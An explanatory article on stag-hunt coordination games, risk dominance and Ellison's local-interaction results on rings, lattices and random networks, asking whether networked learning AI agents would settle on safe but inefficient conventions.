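# Do learning AI agents on networks settle on safe but inefficient conventions?

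## The stag hunt and what it means to be locked in

A convention is a state in which everyone in a population acts the same way and no one gains by changing alone. Driving on the left is a convention, and so is sending documents in a shared file format. Some conventions last even though a different one would serve everyone better. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people think is inefficient but which has so many users that individuals switching on their own are very unlikely to displace it.

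In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Glenn Ellison (1993) studied populations whose members meet only a few neighbours, respond to what those neighbours just did, and occasionally make mistakes. He found that such populations soon settle on the safer of two conventions, even when the other would leave everyone better off. Whether the same holds for AI agents, which learn from rewards or from a written record of past rounds, is a newer question.

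It matters because AI agents increasingly work in groups. *Agentic AI needs a science of interaction* (De Domenico, 2026) describes a shift from stand-alone models to systems of agents that exchange messages, divide labour and coordinate over time. The group can behave differently from its members. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) ran more than 10,000 communities of language-model agents and found that talking to each other made them more accurate on mathematics questions and often moved them to the right on political ones. These agents also tend to have a limited set of partners, which is where Ellison's argument starts. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents in real deployments can rarely all contact one another, because designers fix the channels, agents look for partners suited to a task, and some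 agents are far more active than others.

### A game with two stable outcomes

The standard model of a choice between a safe convention and a better one is the stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a stag only if each stays at his post, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, assigned payoffs to the two-player version. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. Two hunters who hunt the stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts it alone gets nothing.

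| Payoff to the player choosing the row | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Hare | T = 3 | P = 3 |

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by changing alone. Both playing stag is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to hare would drop from 4 to 3. Both playing hare is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to stag would drop from 3 to 0. If one plays stag and the other hare, either player would gain by switching to match the other, so that pair is not an equilibrium. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure (non-random) choices, and the definition of equilibrium does not favour either.

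What a player should do depends on how likely the partner is to play stag. Call that probability p. Stag then pays 4p on average and hare pays 3, so stag is the better choice only when p is above three quarters. The same arithmetic covers a player with many partners who must choose one action for all of them, with p as the share who play stag. For any payoffs of this kind the threshold share is

(P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)],

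which here is 3 / (1 + 3). With few partners the requirement is harsher than "three quarters" sounds. A player with two neighbours needs both of them to play stag, and a player with three needs all three. A player with four is indifferent when three of them play stag, and strictly prefers it only when the fourth joins in.

### Efficient and risk-dominant conventions

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in their 1988 book on equilibrium selection, ranked the equilibria of such a game in two ways. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant, or efficient, if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other does, as stag does in the running example. Risk dominance is based on what a player loses by deviating from each equilibrium while the partner stays put. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives the rule for two players, which is to multiply their losses at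 each equilibrium and pick the equilibrium with the larger product. Each player loses 1 by leaving stag and 3 by leaving hare, so the products are 1 and 9, and hare is risk-dominant.

When the game is the same for both players, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. In the running example, stag's average payoff against such a partner is 2 and hare's is 3. Doubling both averages removes the fractions, so hare is risk-dominant when R + S is less than T + P, which holds in the example because 4 is less than 6.

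It is not obvious which ranking a rational player should follow. Harsanyi and Selten put efficiency first, though they knew the justification was questionable, and Harsanyi reversed the order in 1995. One argument for efficiency is that two players who could talk would persuade each other to hunt stag, and since both know this, they should choose stag without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson were unconvinced. They imagined a bet in which a player wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. The efficient outcome is for both to accept, but accepting makes sense only for a player who is at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept too. Van Damme and Carlsson suspected that many people would hesitate even after a conversation.

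The two rankings do not always conflict. Suppose hares are scarce and worth only 1:

| Payoff to the player choosing the row | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Hare | T = 1 | P = 1 |

This is still a stag hunt, with the same two equilibria. But R + S is now 4 and T + P is 2, so stag is risk-dominant as well as efficient, and the threshold share has fallen to one quarter. If a population of learning agents settles on stag, nobody can tell whether the agents chose it for its higher payoff or because it is safer under uncertainty. A study with payoffs like these cannot show whether agents fall into safe but inefficient conventions, because the game has no such convention.

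Ties are just as uninformative. If the hare is worth 2, both sums are 4 and risk dominance picks neither action. In the naming game, which researchers often use with language models, two agents each pick a word or letter and score if they match. Both rankings are tied in this game. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), a match on any of ten letters scored 100 and a mismatch scored −50. R + S and T + P therefore both equal 50 for any two letters, and a match scores the same whichever letter it is on. Such experiments can show a good deal about whether and how quickly agents agree, but not how they choose between safety and efficiency.

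In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so there is only one equilibrium and no choice between conventions. Repetition can add a second equilibrium. In Skyrms's example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a 60% chance of another. Players choose between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. Over the whole game, two trigger players expect 7.5 each and two defectors expect 5 each. When a trigger player meets a defector, the trigger player expects 4 and the defector 7. These totals make the repeated game a stag hunt, with trigger as stag. Defection is narrowly risk-dominant, because its two possible payoffs add up to 12 and trigger's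 add up to 11.5.

### Who meets whom

A population is well-mixed if any agent can play any other. Otherwise, the agents form a network, in which a link joins each pair who play each other. An agent's neighbours are the agents it is linked to, and its degree is the number of neighbours it has.

Three simple networks matter most here. On a ring, agents are arranged in a circle and play one or more of their nearest neighbours on each side. On a square lattice, agents are arranged in a grid and usually play the four next to them. Modellers often join opposite edges of the grid so that no agent is on a border. In a random regular graph, every agent has the same number of neighbours, but they are chosen at random. All three networks can have degree four, meaning four neighbours per agent, so comparing them shows the effect of how links are arranged when their number is fixed.

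Clustering and path length capture much of the difference. Clustering is the share of pairs of an agent's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other. It is one half on a ring where everyone plays two agents on each side, zero on the square lattice, and close to zero in a large random regular graph. Path length is the average number of links on the shortest route between two agents. With 10,000 agents of degree four, it is about 1,250 on the ring and less than ten in a random regular graph. Montanari and Saberi (2018), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, proved that the arrangement of links can greatly change how fast a risk-dominant action spreads, even when every agent has few neighbours.

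In many real networks, a few agents, called hubs, have far more neighbours than the rest. In the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues built, about half of the 10,000 agents had four or five neighbours, while the best-connected 2.5% had between 36 and 100.

### How agents change their minds

Ellison's players use myopic best response, meaning each one picks the action with the highest payoff against its neighbours' last actions, without considering the future. Under imitation, an agent copies whoever it sees doing well and doesn't need to understand the game.

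The AI agents learn in other ways. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but with some probability, called its exploration rate, it picks at random. A policy-gradient agent holds a probability for each action and adjusts those probabilities directly to raise its expected reward. A language model can also adapt in context, meaning that its weights stay fixed but its choices change because its prompt contains a record of past rounds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, for instance, showed each agent its last two, five or ten interactions as a few lines of text.

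These differences bear on whether Ellison's result carries over. A best responder surrounded by new stag players switches to stag at once, because it reacts to what they do. A Q-learner that has played hare for a long time has only an old estimate of stag's payoff, and must try stag again to find out that the payoff has changed.

### Three meanings of "locked in"

People who say a population is locked in to a convention can mean any of three things. We can distinguish them with a case in which 100 well-mixed agents play the running example and all best-respond every round.

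"Locked in" can mean that a population's starting point determines where it ends up. If 80 of the 100 agents begin with stag and nobody makes mistakes, everyone plays stag from the next round on, but if only 70 do, everyone ends up playing hare. Weidenholzer calls this path dependence. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert use "locking in" in roughly this way, for groups of 16 agents that settled into a stable mix of several letters within a run of 1,600 rounds.

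Being locked in can also refer to how long the population stays where it is. If each agent mistakenly plays the other action one time in a hundred, a population where everyone plays stag abandons that convention only when at least 25 agents err in the same round, enough to push the others below the three-quarters threshold. The wait for that is about 10²⁷ rounds, so a population that starts at stag will in practice stay there, even though hare is risk-dominant.

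Finally, "locked in" can refer to where the population spends most of its time in the very long run. Getting from hare back to stag takes at least 76 simultaneous mistakes, and the wait for those is about 10¹²⁹ rounds. Over a long enough run, the population would therefore spend a vanishing fraction of its time on stag. A convention is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become vanishingly rare, and here only hare qualifies. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, developed this use of rare mistakes to choose between equilibria. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, later related a convention's long-run stability to how fast a population moves towards and away from it.

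Ellison (1993) accepted that a well-mixed population also favours the risk-dominant convention in the long run. In a large one, though, the wait is so long that the convention anyone would observe depends on the population's history. He found that when players have only a few neighbours, the wait can become short enough for the long-run prediction to matter.

Most experiments with AI agents measure only where a run ends. Passaro and colleagues, for example, started their agents with empty memories and stopped a run when 98% of interactions succeeded, or after 100,000 rounds. They also planted agents that never change their word, to see how many it takes to overturn a convention. This test comes closer to measuring how firmly a population is stuck, but a stubborn minority disrupts a convention differently than rare, independent mistakes do.

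A stag hunt run that begins at random and ends at hare is weak evidence for Ellison's mechanism. When agents first choose at random, about half of them play stag, well short of the three quarters needed to make stag the best response. Best responders in a large well-mixed population would then move to hare without making any mistakes. A better test would start everyone at stag, let the agents err or explore at a low rate, and record whether hare takes over and how long that takes.

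## Ellison's proof for players on a ring

Ellison's proof covers the case least favourable to hare, in which everyone already plays stag. It shows how a few mistakes can lead everyone to switch to hare, and how long that takes. The argument is easiest to follow in comparison with the well-mixed model that came just before it.

### The well-mixed benchmark

Mailath and colleagues modelled a finite, well-mixed population. In each period, players choose whichever action currently does better, but each player has a small probability ε of choosing the other one by mistake. The mistakes can represent slips, deliberate experiments, or newcomers who don't know the history. Weidenholzer presents the model with myopic best response. In the original, players switched to the action that had earned more on average, which is closer to imitation, but both rules favour the same convention.

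In the running example with 100 players, 25 must err at once to move the population from stag to hare, and 76 to move it back. These counts follow from each player's total payoff against its 99 partners. If 75 partners play stag and 24 play hare, the player earns 75 × 4 = 300 from stag and 99 × 3 = 297 from hare, so it plays stag. If 74 play stag and 25 play hare, stag earns only 74 × 4 = 296, so the player switches to hare.

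After 25 mistakes in an all-stag population, the 75 players who did not err therefore switch to hare in the next period. The 25 who did err see only 24 other hare players and go back to stag, but a period later they face 75 hare players and switch to hare for good. A player stays with stag only if at least 75 others play it too, so moving the population from hare to stag takes 76 mistakes.

Each extra simultaneous mistake makes an event rarer by a factor of roughly ε, so as ε shrinks, the share of time the population spends at stag falls roughly in proportion to ε⁵¹, which is why only hare is stochastically stable. This result doesn't depend on the particular payoffs, because the risk-dominant action is the better reply even when slightly fewer than half of a player's partners choose it. In a large enough population, mistakes by fewer than half the players are therefore enough to move everyone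 to that action, while moving everyone away from it takes mistakes by more than half.

In 1993, Peyton Young used a different model and also found that a population playing two-action coordination games settles on the risk-dominant convention in the long run. As Weidenholzer describes the model, one player from each of several groups, such as buyers and sellers, plays in each period, and each player responds to an incomplete sample of recent play.

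### The border between stag and hare

Ellison changed who plays whom. The 100 players sit in a circle, and each plays only its two neighbors, using the same action against both. Suppose a run of hare players is next to a run of stag players.

Players away from the border have two neighbours who play as they do, and no reason to change. A player on either side of the border has one stag neighbour and one hare neighbour. Playing stag earns 4 from the first and 0 from the second, a total of 4, while playing hare earns 3 from each, a total of 6. The stag player at the border therefore switches to hare and the hare player stays with hare, so the border can move only into the stag run.

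| Period | Ten neighbouring players (S = stag, H = hare) |
|---|---|
| 0 | S S S S H H S S S S |
| 1 | S S S H H H H S S S |
| 2 | S S H H H H H H S S |
| 3 | S H H H H H H H H S |

Two adjacent hare players are enough to start this. Each keeps playing hare because one hare neighbour is enough, and the run of hare players then grows by one at each end every period. On a ring of 100, it covers everyone after 49 periods. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, restates the argument for players on an endless line, where the run grows without limit.

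Stag cannot spread this way. If ten adjacent players in a hare population all play stag by mistake, the two at the ends of the group switch back to hare each period, so none is playing stag after five periods.

A border player's partners split evenly between the two actions, and the risk-dominant action is by definition the better reply to an even split. How much better off everyone would be at stag doesn't affect this choice. Suppose every player gets an extra 10 whenever the partner plays stag, whatever the player's own action. Two stag players now get 14 each, while two hare players still get 3 each. But a stag player at the border would get 14 + 0 from stag and 13 + 3 from hare, and so still switches to hare. The extra 10 depends only on the neighbour's choice, so it cannot change a player's best response, and the population still moves to hare even though it now gives up much more by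 doing so.

### More than two neighbours

Ellison's model also allows k neighbours on each side. Where a long run of stag players meets a long run of hare players, the last stag player's neighbours are again evenly split, so this player switches to hare. The hare player across the border faces the same split and keeps playing hare.

The difference is how large a run of hare players must be to survive its first few periods. A run of k + 1 always survives, because each member has the other k as neighbours and they make up half of its partners. A smaller run may be enough, depending on the game. In the running example, hare is the better reply once more than a quarter of a player's partners choose it. With six neighbours that means two of them, so three hare players in a row can survive because each has the other two as neighbours.

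A larger neighbourhood makes hare harder to start, but it also makes hare spread faster. With six neighbours, the player just outside a run of three sees three hare players and the next player sees two, so both switch in the same period. The run gains four players a period instead of two and covers a ring of 100 in 25 periods. A large enough neighbourhood turns the ring back into a well-mixed population. With 49 neighbours on each side, each of 100 players has 98 partners and again needs to see about 25 of them playing hare before switching.

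### How long 100 players wait

When each player errs one time in a hundred, the well-mixed population's wait of about 10²⁷ periods follows from the probability that exactly 25 of the 100 err in the same period. That probability is

C(100, 25) × 0.01²⁵ × 0.99⁷⁵,

where C(100, 25), about 2.4 × 10²³, is the number of ways to choose the 25. The product is about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁷, and adding the cases with more than 25 mistakes raises it only to 1.2 × 10⁻²⁷. A computer that ran a million periods a second would need more than 20 trillion years, on average, to reach one such period.

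On the ring with two neighbours, two adjacent mistakes are enough to start the change. There are 100 adjacent pairs, and both players in a given pair make a mistake in the same period once in 10,000 periods, so this happens to some pair about once in 100 periods. The change then takes 49 periods to spread, for a total of about 150 periods.

The gap widens as the population grows, because the well-mixed population needs a fixed share of its members to err, whereas the ring needs two adjacent players wherever they happen to be:

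| Players | Simultaneous mistakes needed if well-mixed | Average wait if well-mixed (periods) | Average wait for two adjacent mistakes on the ring (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 730,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 25 | 10²⁷ | 100 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 4 × 10²⁶⁰ | 11 |

The ring figures are, if anything, too conservative, because even a lone mistake spreads when everyone revises in the same period. If player 50 errs, players 49 and 51 switch to hare in the next period, while player 50, having seen two stag neighbours, returns to stag. A period later, players 48, 50 and 52 play hare. After about 50 periods, hare and stag alternate around the whole ring, and every player changes action every period. One further mistake, by any player who was due to play stag, starts a second wave of hare that fills the gaps.

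With 100 players each erring one time in a hundred, there is about one mistake per period, so waves start in several places at once. A player's choice after 25 periods can depend on its own latest choice, its two neighbours' choices the period before, three players' choices the period before that, and so on back to the start. The chance that none of these 325 choices was a mistake is 0.99³²⁵, or about 4%. If at least one was a mistake, hare has almost always spread to the player. Allowing for players who choose stag by mistake, about 95% of the ring plays hare after 25 periods.

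That calculation doesn't depend on the size of the ring, so the same figure would hold for a million players. A single run of hare players would need half a million periods to spread around a ring that large, but more runs start on a larger ring, so it doesn't take longer to cover.

Ellison's formal proof relies on the same fact. According to *Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016), the proof takes a small stretch of the ring and assumes the worst case, in which nobody outside it ever plays hare, the risk-dominant action. Even then, everyone in the stretch very probably plays hare after some fixed number of periods. The whole ring is made up of such stretches, and joining them can only speed up the spread of hare, since neighbours outside a stretch may in fact be playing it.

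Ellison and colleagues also give a newer proof, which uses a quantity that rises on average until hare is the best reply for most players. The number of hare players alone does not always rise on average. When one long run of hare players covers more than half of a large ring, more players switch out of hare by mistake than into it, and the run grows too little at its two ends to make up for the loss. The proof therefore uses a weighted sum of the number of hare players and the number of players for whom hare is the best reply. A single hare mistake among stag players makes hare the best reply for two neighbours, while a single stag mistake among hare players changes nobody's best reply. Ellison and colleagues describe these proofs for a game in which the risk-dominant convention is also the efficient one, but the reasoning also covers the stag hunt because best responders ignore efficiency.

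### When players revise at different times

So far all players have revised at the same time. In Weidenholzer's version, each player gets a chance to revise only with some probability in each period. The alternating pattern then ends, because eventually some player doesn't switch when the others do and two hare players end up side by side.

When players revise one at a time in random order, one mistake is enough on the ring, instead of two adjacent ones. Suppose player 50 switches to hare by mistake. If player 49 or 51 is the next of the three to revise, that player also switches to hare, and both then keep playing it. If player 50 revises first, the mistake disappears. Each of the three is equally likely to revise first, so a lone mistake produces a lasting pair two times in three. Counting 100 revisions as one period, the first lasting pair appears after about a period and a half, and the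 run of hare players then grows by about two a period. With k neighbours on each side, k adjacent mistakes are enough.

Staggered revision shortens the wait much less in the well-mixed population. Mistakes now last until the player's next turn and can accumulate, but 25 players must still be playing hare at the same time, even though almost all of them have a reason to switch back. For 100 players, the wait falls to about 5 × 10²⁵ periods.

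### The radius and coradius test

In 2000 Ellison turned this kind of counting into a general test that uses two numbers for each convention. The radius is the smallest number of mistakes that can take a population out of the convention's basin of attraction, the set of states from which ordinary updating is certain to lead back to the convention. The coradius is the smallest number of mistakes that can bring the population to the convention from whichever other state requires the most.

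If a convention's radius is larger than its coradius, it is the only stochastically stable one. The coradius also bounds the wait: as ε shrinks, the expected time to reach the convention grows no faster than 1/ε raised to the power of the coradius. For hare in the running example, with players revising at different times, the numbers are these:

| 100 players | Radius of hare | Coradius of hare |
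|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 75 | 25 |
| Ring with two neighbours each | 50 | 1 |

The well-mixed radius is 75 here, rather than 76, because with exactly 75 players at stag the outcome depends on who revises next. On the ring, hare would spread again from any two adjacent players still choosing it. Mistakes must therefore break up every such pair, which requires errors by every second player, 50 in all.

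Hare passes the test in both populations. By this count, it is somewhat easier to dislodge on the ring, but the number of mistakes needed to bring it in falls much further, from 25 in the well-mixed population to 1 on the ring. This second number determines how quickly hare takes over. If players make mistakes half as often, the wait roughly doubles on the ring but grows by a factor of about 2²⁵, or 34 million, in the well-mixed population.

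On a ring of N players, each with k neighbours on each side, hare's coradius is at most k and its radius is at least N/(k + 1). Weidenholzer gives N greater than (k + 1)² as the condition for hare to be the only stochastically stable convention. A ring of 100 players meets this condition with up to 16 neighbours per player. A ring that fails it would not necessarily settle on stag, because the bounds hold for every risk-dominant action and are loose for one as strongly favoured as hare is here.

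Ellison observed that evolution is faster when it can take small steps between intermediate steady states than when it needs one large jump. On the ring, the alternating pattern is an intermediate steady state. When everyone revises together, going straight from all stag to all hare takes two mistakes in the same period. But one mistake can lead to the alternating pattern, which then persists until another mistake completes the change, so the two mistakes can happen in different periods. To account for such steps, the test has a refinement called the "modified coradius", which adds up the mistakes along the path and subtracts the radius of each intermediate steady state on the way. Here that gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the wait grows like 1/ε and not like 1/ε². The estimate based on waiting for two neighbours to make mistakes simultaneously was therefore too cautious.

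### The same convention, reached sooner

In symmetric games with two actions, like the stag hunt, the ring thus changes how soon the population reaches the risk-dominant convention but not which convention is stochastically stable. With three actions, the stochastically stable convention on a ring can differ from the one in a well-mixed population. Weidenholzer works through an example of Young's with actions A, B and C. In a large well-mixed population, B is stochastically stable because leaving it takes mistakes by two fifths of the players, while reaching it takes mistakes by at most three eighths. On a ring where each player has two neighbours, one player who switches from C to B by mistake can make B spread, and one who then switches from B to A by mistake can make A spread. No single mistake can dislodge A, so A is stochastically stable on the ring.

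Adding a third action can change the well-mixed result, even if that action is worse than both stag and hare against any partner. Suppose hare has such a low payoff against the new action that stag becomes the better reply as soon as one player uses it. In a well-mixed population, a single mistaken use of the new action can then move everyone from hare to stag. On a large ring, the same mistake moves only the players nearby, and hare then spreads back from both sides.

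Given these waiting times, the model predicts that a thousand well-mixed players who start at stag will still be there after 10,000 periods, so an experiment with this result is no evidence against the model. But if players on a ring start at stag, err one time in a hundred and are still at stag after a few hundred periods, they are not behaving as Ellison assumed.

However, if 20 well-mixed players each make a mistake 10% of the time, five or more make one in the same period about once every 23 periods, so they too leave stag almost at once. A Q-learning agent with two actions makes mistakes at this rate when it explores 20% of the time, because half of its random picks are the action it already favours. An experiment with few agents and frequent exploration may therefore show little difference between a ring and a well-mixed population, even if every agent is a perfect best responder.

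### What the proof assumes

Each of the following assumptions does a definite job in the argument.

- Players know the payoffs. The stag player at the border works out that hare would earn 6 without ever having tried it.
- Players observe what their neighbours did, and observe it correctly. One hare player next door changes the best reply at once only if the player beside it notices.
- Memory goes back one period. A player who also weighed older rounds would take longer to switch, and might ignore a neighbour's brief mistake altogether.
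- Mistakes are independent, and equally likely whatever the player is doing and however well it is going. The figure of one in 10,000 for a given pair comes from multiplying two separate chances of one in a hundred.
- The network stays fixed. A stag player at the border cannot drop the hare neighbour and look for another stag player.
- Each player uses the same action with all its neighbours. Morris points out that the problem becomes interesting only under this condition. A player free to choose separately for each neighbour could play hare with one and stag with the other, and hare would not spread past the border.
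- Players have no foresight. Nobody keeps playing stag at a loss for a few periods in the hope of bringing a neighbour back to it.

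## How network shape, kinds of mistake and memory change the proof

Hare spreads unusually easily on a ring, because the player at the edge of a long run of hare players always has half its neighbours inside the run. On a square lattice, a player just outside a block of hare players touches only one of them. In the running example, a player with one hare neighbour out of four is indifferent, since stag and hare both give a total payoff of 12. To avoid the tie, suppose for now that a hare is worth 2.5. Hare is still risk-dominant, because R + S is 4 and T + P is 5, but for a player with four neighbours, hare is now the better reply only if at least two of them play it.

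Ellison's 2000 paper works out the lattice case, and Weidenholzer goes through the steps. If two diagonally adjacent players play hare by mistake, the two players who would complete the square each have two hare neighbours. They switch, and all four then have a reason to keep playing hare. Everyone outside the square has at most one hare neighbour, so the square grows only after another mistake. If a player beside it plays hare by mistake, the next player along that side has two hare neighbours and switches, and so on until hare has gained a whole new layer. Eventually hare fills a complete row and a complete column. It then spreads to everyone without further mistakes, because the players in the corners between the row and column always have two hare neighbours.

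On the ring, mistakes are needed only to start the spread, while on the lattice they are also needed to keep it going. No step needs more than two mistakes at once, so the wait still grows only like 1/ε², however large the lattice is.

If the population starts out mixed, hare may take over without any mistakes. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, studied best responders on a lattice who revise in random order and never make mistakes. When one hare neighbour out of four is enough to make a player choose hare, as it is if a hare is worth slightly more than 3, two adjacent hare players are certain to convert everyone. A single hare player does so four times in five, and fails only if it revises before any of its neighbours. Morris cites a 2000 result by Lee and Valentinyi which suggests that hare should take over a large lattice even when each player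 needs two hare neighbours, as long as at least a small share of players, scattered at random, start at hare.

### How far an action spreads by itself

Morris studied when an action can spread from a finite group to an infinite population through best responses alone. Every network has a contagion threshold, and an action can spread this way only if the share of neighbours who must play it to make it a best response is no higher than that threshold. With Hare's payoff back at 3, that share is one quarter for Hare.

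| Network | Contagion threshold | Does hare spread by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours each | 1/2 | Yes |
| Square lattice, four neighbours each | 1/4 | Only if indifferent players choose hare |
| Square lattice with diagonals, eight neighbours each | 3/8 | Yes |
| Hierarchy, one superior and four subordinates each | 1/5 | No |
| Row of teams of four, with one link to each adjacent team per player | 1/5 | No |

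No network has a threshold above one half. Morris proves this by counting the links between players who have adopted the action and players who haven't. Each new adopter removes its links to earlier adopters from this count and adds its links to everyone else. If players adopt only when more than half their neighbours already have, each adoption lowers the count. The count starts out finite, so the spread must stop. Stag needs three quarters of a player's neighbours, so it cannot spread from a finite group on any network of this kind.

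Stag can survive next to hare, though. In the row of teams, each player has three teammates and one neighbour in the team on either side. If one adjacent team plays hare, each member of a stag team still earns 16 from stag and 15 from hare, so the team keeps playing stag. A stag team with hare teams on both sides switches to hare, because its members would earn only 12 from stag. Two adjacent stag teams with hare teams on either side both keep playing stag, since each member has just one hare neighbour.

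Rare mistakes can still switch such teams to hare, because when two members err at about the same time, hare becomes the better reply for the other two. This can happen in each team separately, so the wait doesn't grow with the number of teams. More generally, players reach hare quickly if each belongs to a small, close-knit group, even if the groups have no links to each other. Morris credits this condition to Peyton Young. Opolot and Azomahou's *Strategic diffusion in networks through contagion* develops a related threshold for spread from a group whose size doesn't depend on the size of the population.

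Morris also proved that the threshold is close to one half if two conditions hold. Players far from the starting group must all have roughly the same share of their neighbours on the side nearer to it, and the number of players within n steps of anyone must grow slowly with n. When growth is slow, neighbours usually share neighbours (clustering) and paths are long, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters. Cartwright (2004) separated them in *Contagion and the Emergence of Convention in Small Worlds* by using small-world networks, which combine high clustering with short paths.

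Cartwright began with 1,000 players on a ring, each with five neighbours on either side, and rewired each link to a random player with some fixed probability. He then started a group of players on the risk-dominant action and let everyone best-respond without mistakes. The results below are for the running example's threshold of one quarter, which means three hare neighbours out of ten.

| Chance of rewiring each link | Planted hare players needed to convert more than half the population in all ten trials | Periods for hare to grow from 500 to 800 players |
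|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 50 |
| 2% | 5 | 49 |
| 7% | 5 | 28 |
| 27% | 16 | 2 |
| 100% | 104 | 1 |

Rewiring 10% of the ring's links cut the typical path from about 50 steps to 4.4 but lowered clustering only from 0.67 to 0.49. Five planted players were still enough at about that level of rewiring, so Cartwright concluded that clustering determines whether a small group is enough. In the fully rewired network, the number needed grew with the population, from 104 of 1,000 players to 284 of 3,000, much as it does in a well-mixed population.

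Hare also has to be a clear favourite. When players needed five hare neighbours out of ten, a group of nine was enough on an almost intact ring, but rewiring about seven of the 5,000 links raised the required group size to 180. Cartwright placed these groups by hand, so their sizes indicate how many mistakes a change would take, but not how long it would be before those mistakes occurred.

### When costly mistakes are rarer

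So far every mistake has been equally likely, whatever it costs. Under the logit rule, also known as log-linear learning, a player chooses hare with probability

e^(β·u(hare)) / [e^(β·u(hare)) + e^(β·u(stag))],

where u is the action's total payoff against the neighbours' current choices. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows the rule approaches best response. Many Q-learning agents use the same formula with estimated payoffs in place of actual ones.

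On a ring where everyone has two neighbours, a stag player among stag players loses 2 by switching to hare, and at β = 2.3 it makes that mistake about one time in a hundred. A hare player among hare players loses 6 by switching to stag, so at the same β it makes that mistake only about once in a million times. Logit mistakes therefore favour hare even more than uniform ones do.

A single number, called the potential, captures the incentives of every player at once. Whenever a player switches, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. In the running example it is

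Φ = (number of links between two stag players) + 3 × (number of links between two hare players).

Each weight is the amount a player loses per neighbour by leaving that equilibrium, which is R − T = 1 for stag and P − S = 3 for hare. When the stag player with two stag neighbours switches to hare, two stag links disappear and the potential falls by 2, which matches the player's loss.

If players revise one at a time, in random order, the share of time the population spends in any state is proportional to e^(βΦ). Blume studied this process in a separate 1993 paper, and Weidenholzer reports that in two-action coordination games the population converges to the risk-dominant convention in the long run as the noise fades. On a network with L links, the potential Φ is 3L when everyone plays hare and L when everyone plays stag. The population therefore spends e^(2βL) times as long at all-hare as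 at all-stag, no matter how the links are arranged.

The arrangement does affect how long a population that starts at stag takes to leave. Montanari and Saberi calculated this wait from the potential that the population has to lose along the way. When players switch to hare one at a time, the early ones lose by switching and later ones gain. The wait grows exponentially with the highest net loss they accumulate, assuming they switch in the order that keeps this peak as low as possible. The table shows the peak for a hare worth 2.5 and networks in which everyone has four neighbours.

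| Hare players so far | Ring | Square lattice | Large random regular network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 9 | −6 | 6 | 22 |
| 16 | −20 | 0 | 36 |

On the ring, the third hare player has two hare neighbours and gains by switching. Reaching that point takes longer on the lattice, but the total loss never rises above 10, however many players there are. In a large random network, a player's neighbours rarely know each other, so each new hare player has only one hare neighbour and loses another 2. The total loss keeps rising until hare players make up a fixed share of the population.

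Montanari and Saberi proved the general version for large β. If players have positions in space and only nearby players interact, the highest total stays bounded as the population grows. In random regular networks, the highest total grows in proportion to the number of players, so the wait grows exponentially with that number. When a hare is worth 3, this holds if each player has five or more neighbours. They also proved that the wait is exponential under Ellison's uniform mistakes if every small group in the network has many neighbours outside the group and hare's advantage is small enough.

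The same paper finds exponential waits in small-world networks with many long links, but its proof, too, requires hare's advantage to be small. Cartwright's small worlds also became hard to convert when the two actions were nearly tied, so the two results don't appear to conflict. In the running example, where hare needs only a quarter of a player's neighbours, a moderate number of long links probably does little to protect stag.

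### Noise that does not fade

*Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies a stag hunt with logit players, keeping β fixed instead of letting the noise fade. It defines coordination as everyone playing the action with the highest potential. It proves that the share of time players spend coordinated rises with the number of neighbours in regular networks, and with every link added to any network.

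Which convention gains depends on the threshold share for stag, which Wang and colleagues call task difficulty. The favoured convention is stag when task difficulty is below one half, as in their numerical examples, which use 0.3, and hare when it is above. The proofs work the same way in both cases, so in the running example, with a task difficulty of 0.75, extra links make all-hare more common. For 14 players, their bound guarantees all-hare at least 90% of the time once β reaches about 1.2 with four neighbours each, or about 0.6 with eight.

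The bound improves when players have more neighbours because each player adds up its payoffs across all of them. A wrong choice then loses the player more in total, and logit players make mistakes less often when the loss is larger. If players responded to their average payoff per neighbour instead, the bound would no longer improve with the number of neighbours. The result may therefore not apply to agents whose rewards don't grow with the number of partners.

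For a fixed number of links, Wang and colleagues found that regular networks produce the most coordination when β is small or the population is very large. Between those cases, they proved only that a regular network maximises a lower bound on coordination, and did not establish whether it always maximises coordination itself.

A small example suggests why it helps for players to have equal numbers of neighbours. In an all-hare population, a player with two neighbours loses 6 by switching to stag. If one player has one neighbour and another has three, their losses are 3 and 9. At β = 0.5, the states in which exactly one of the two players has switched have a combined weight, relative to all-hare, of 0.10 when both have two neighbours and 0.23 when they have one and three. The extra switching by the player with one neighbour outweighs the reduced switching by the player with three.

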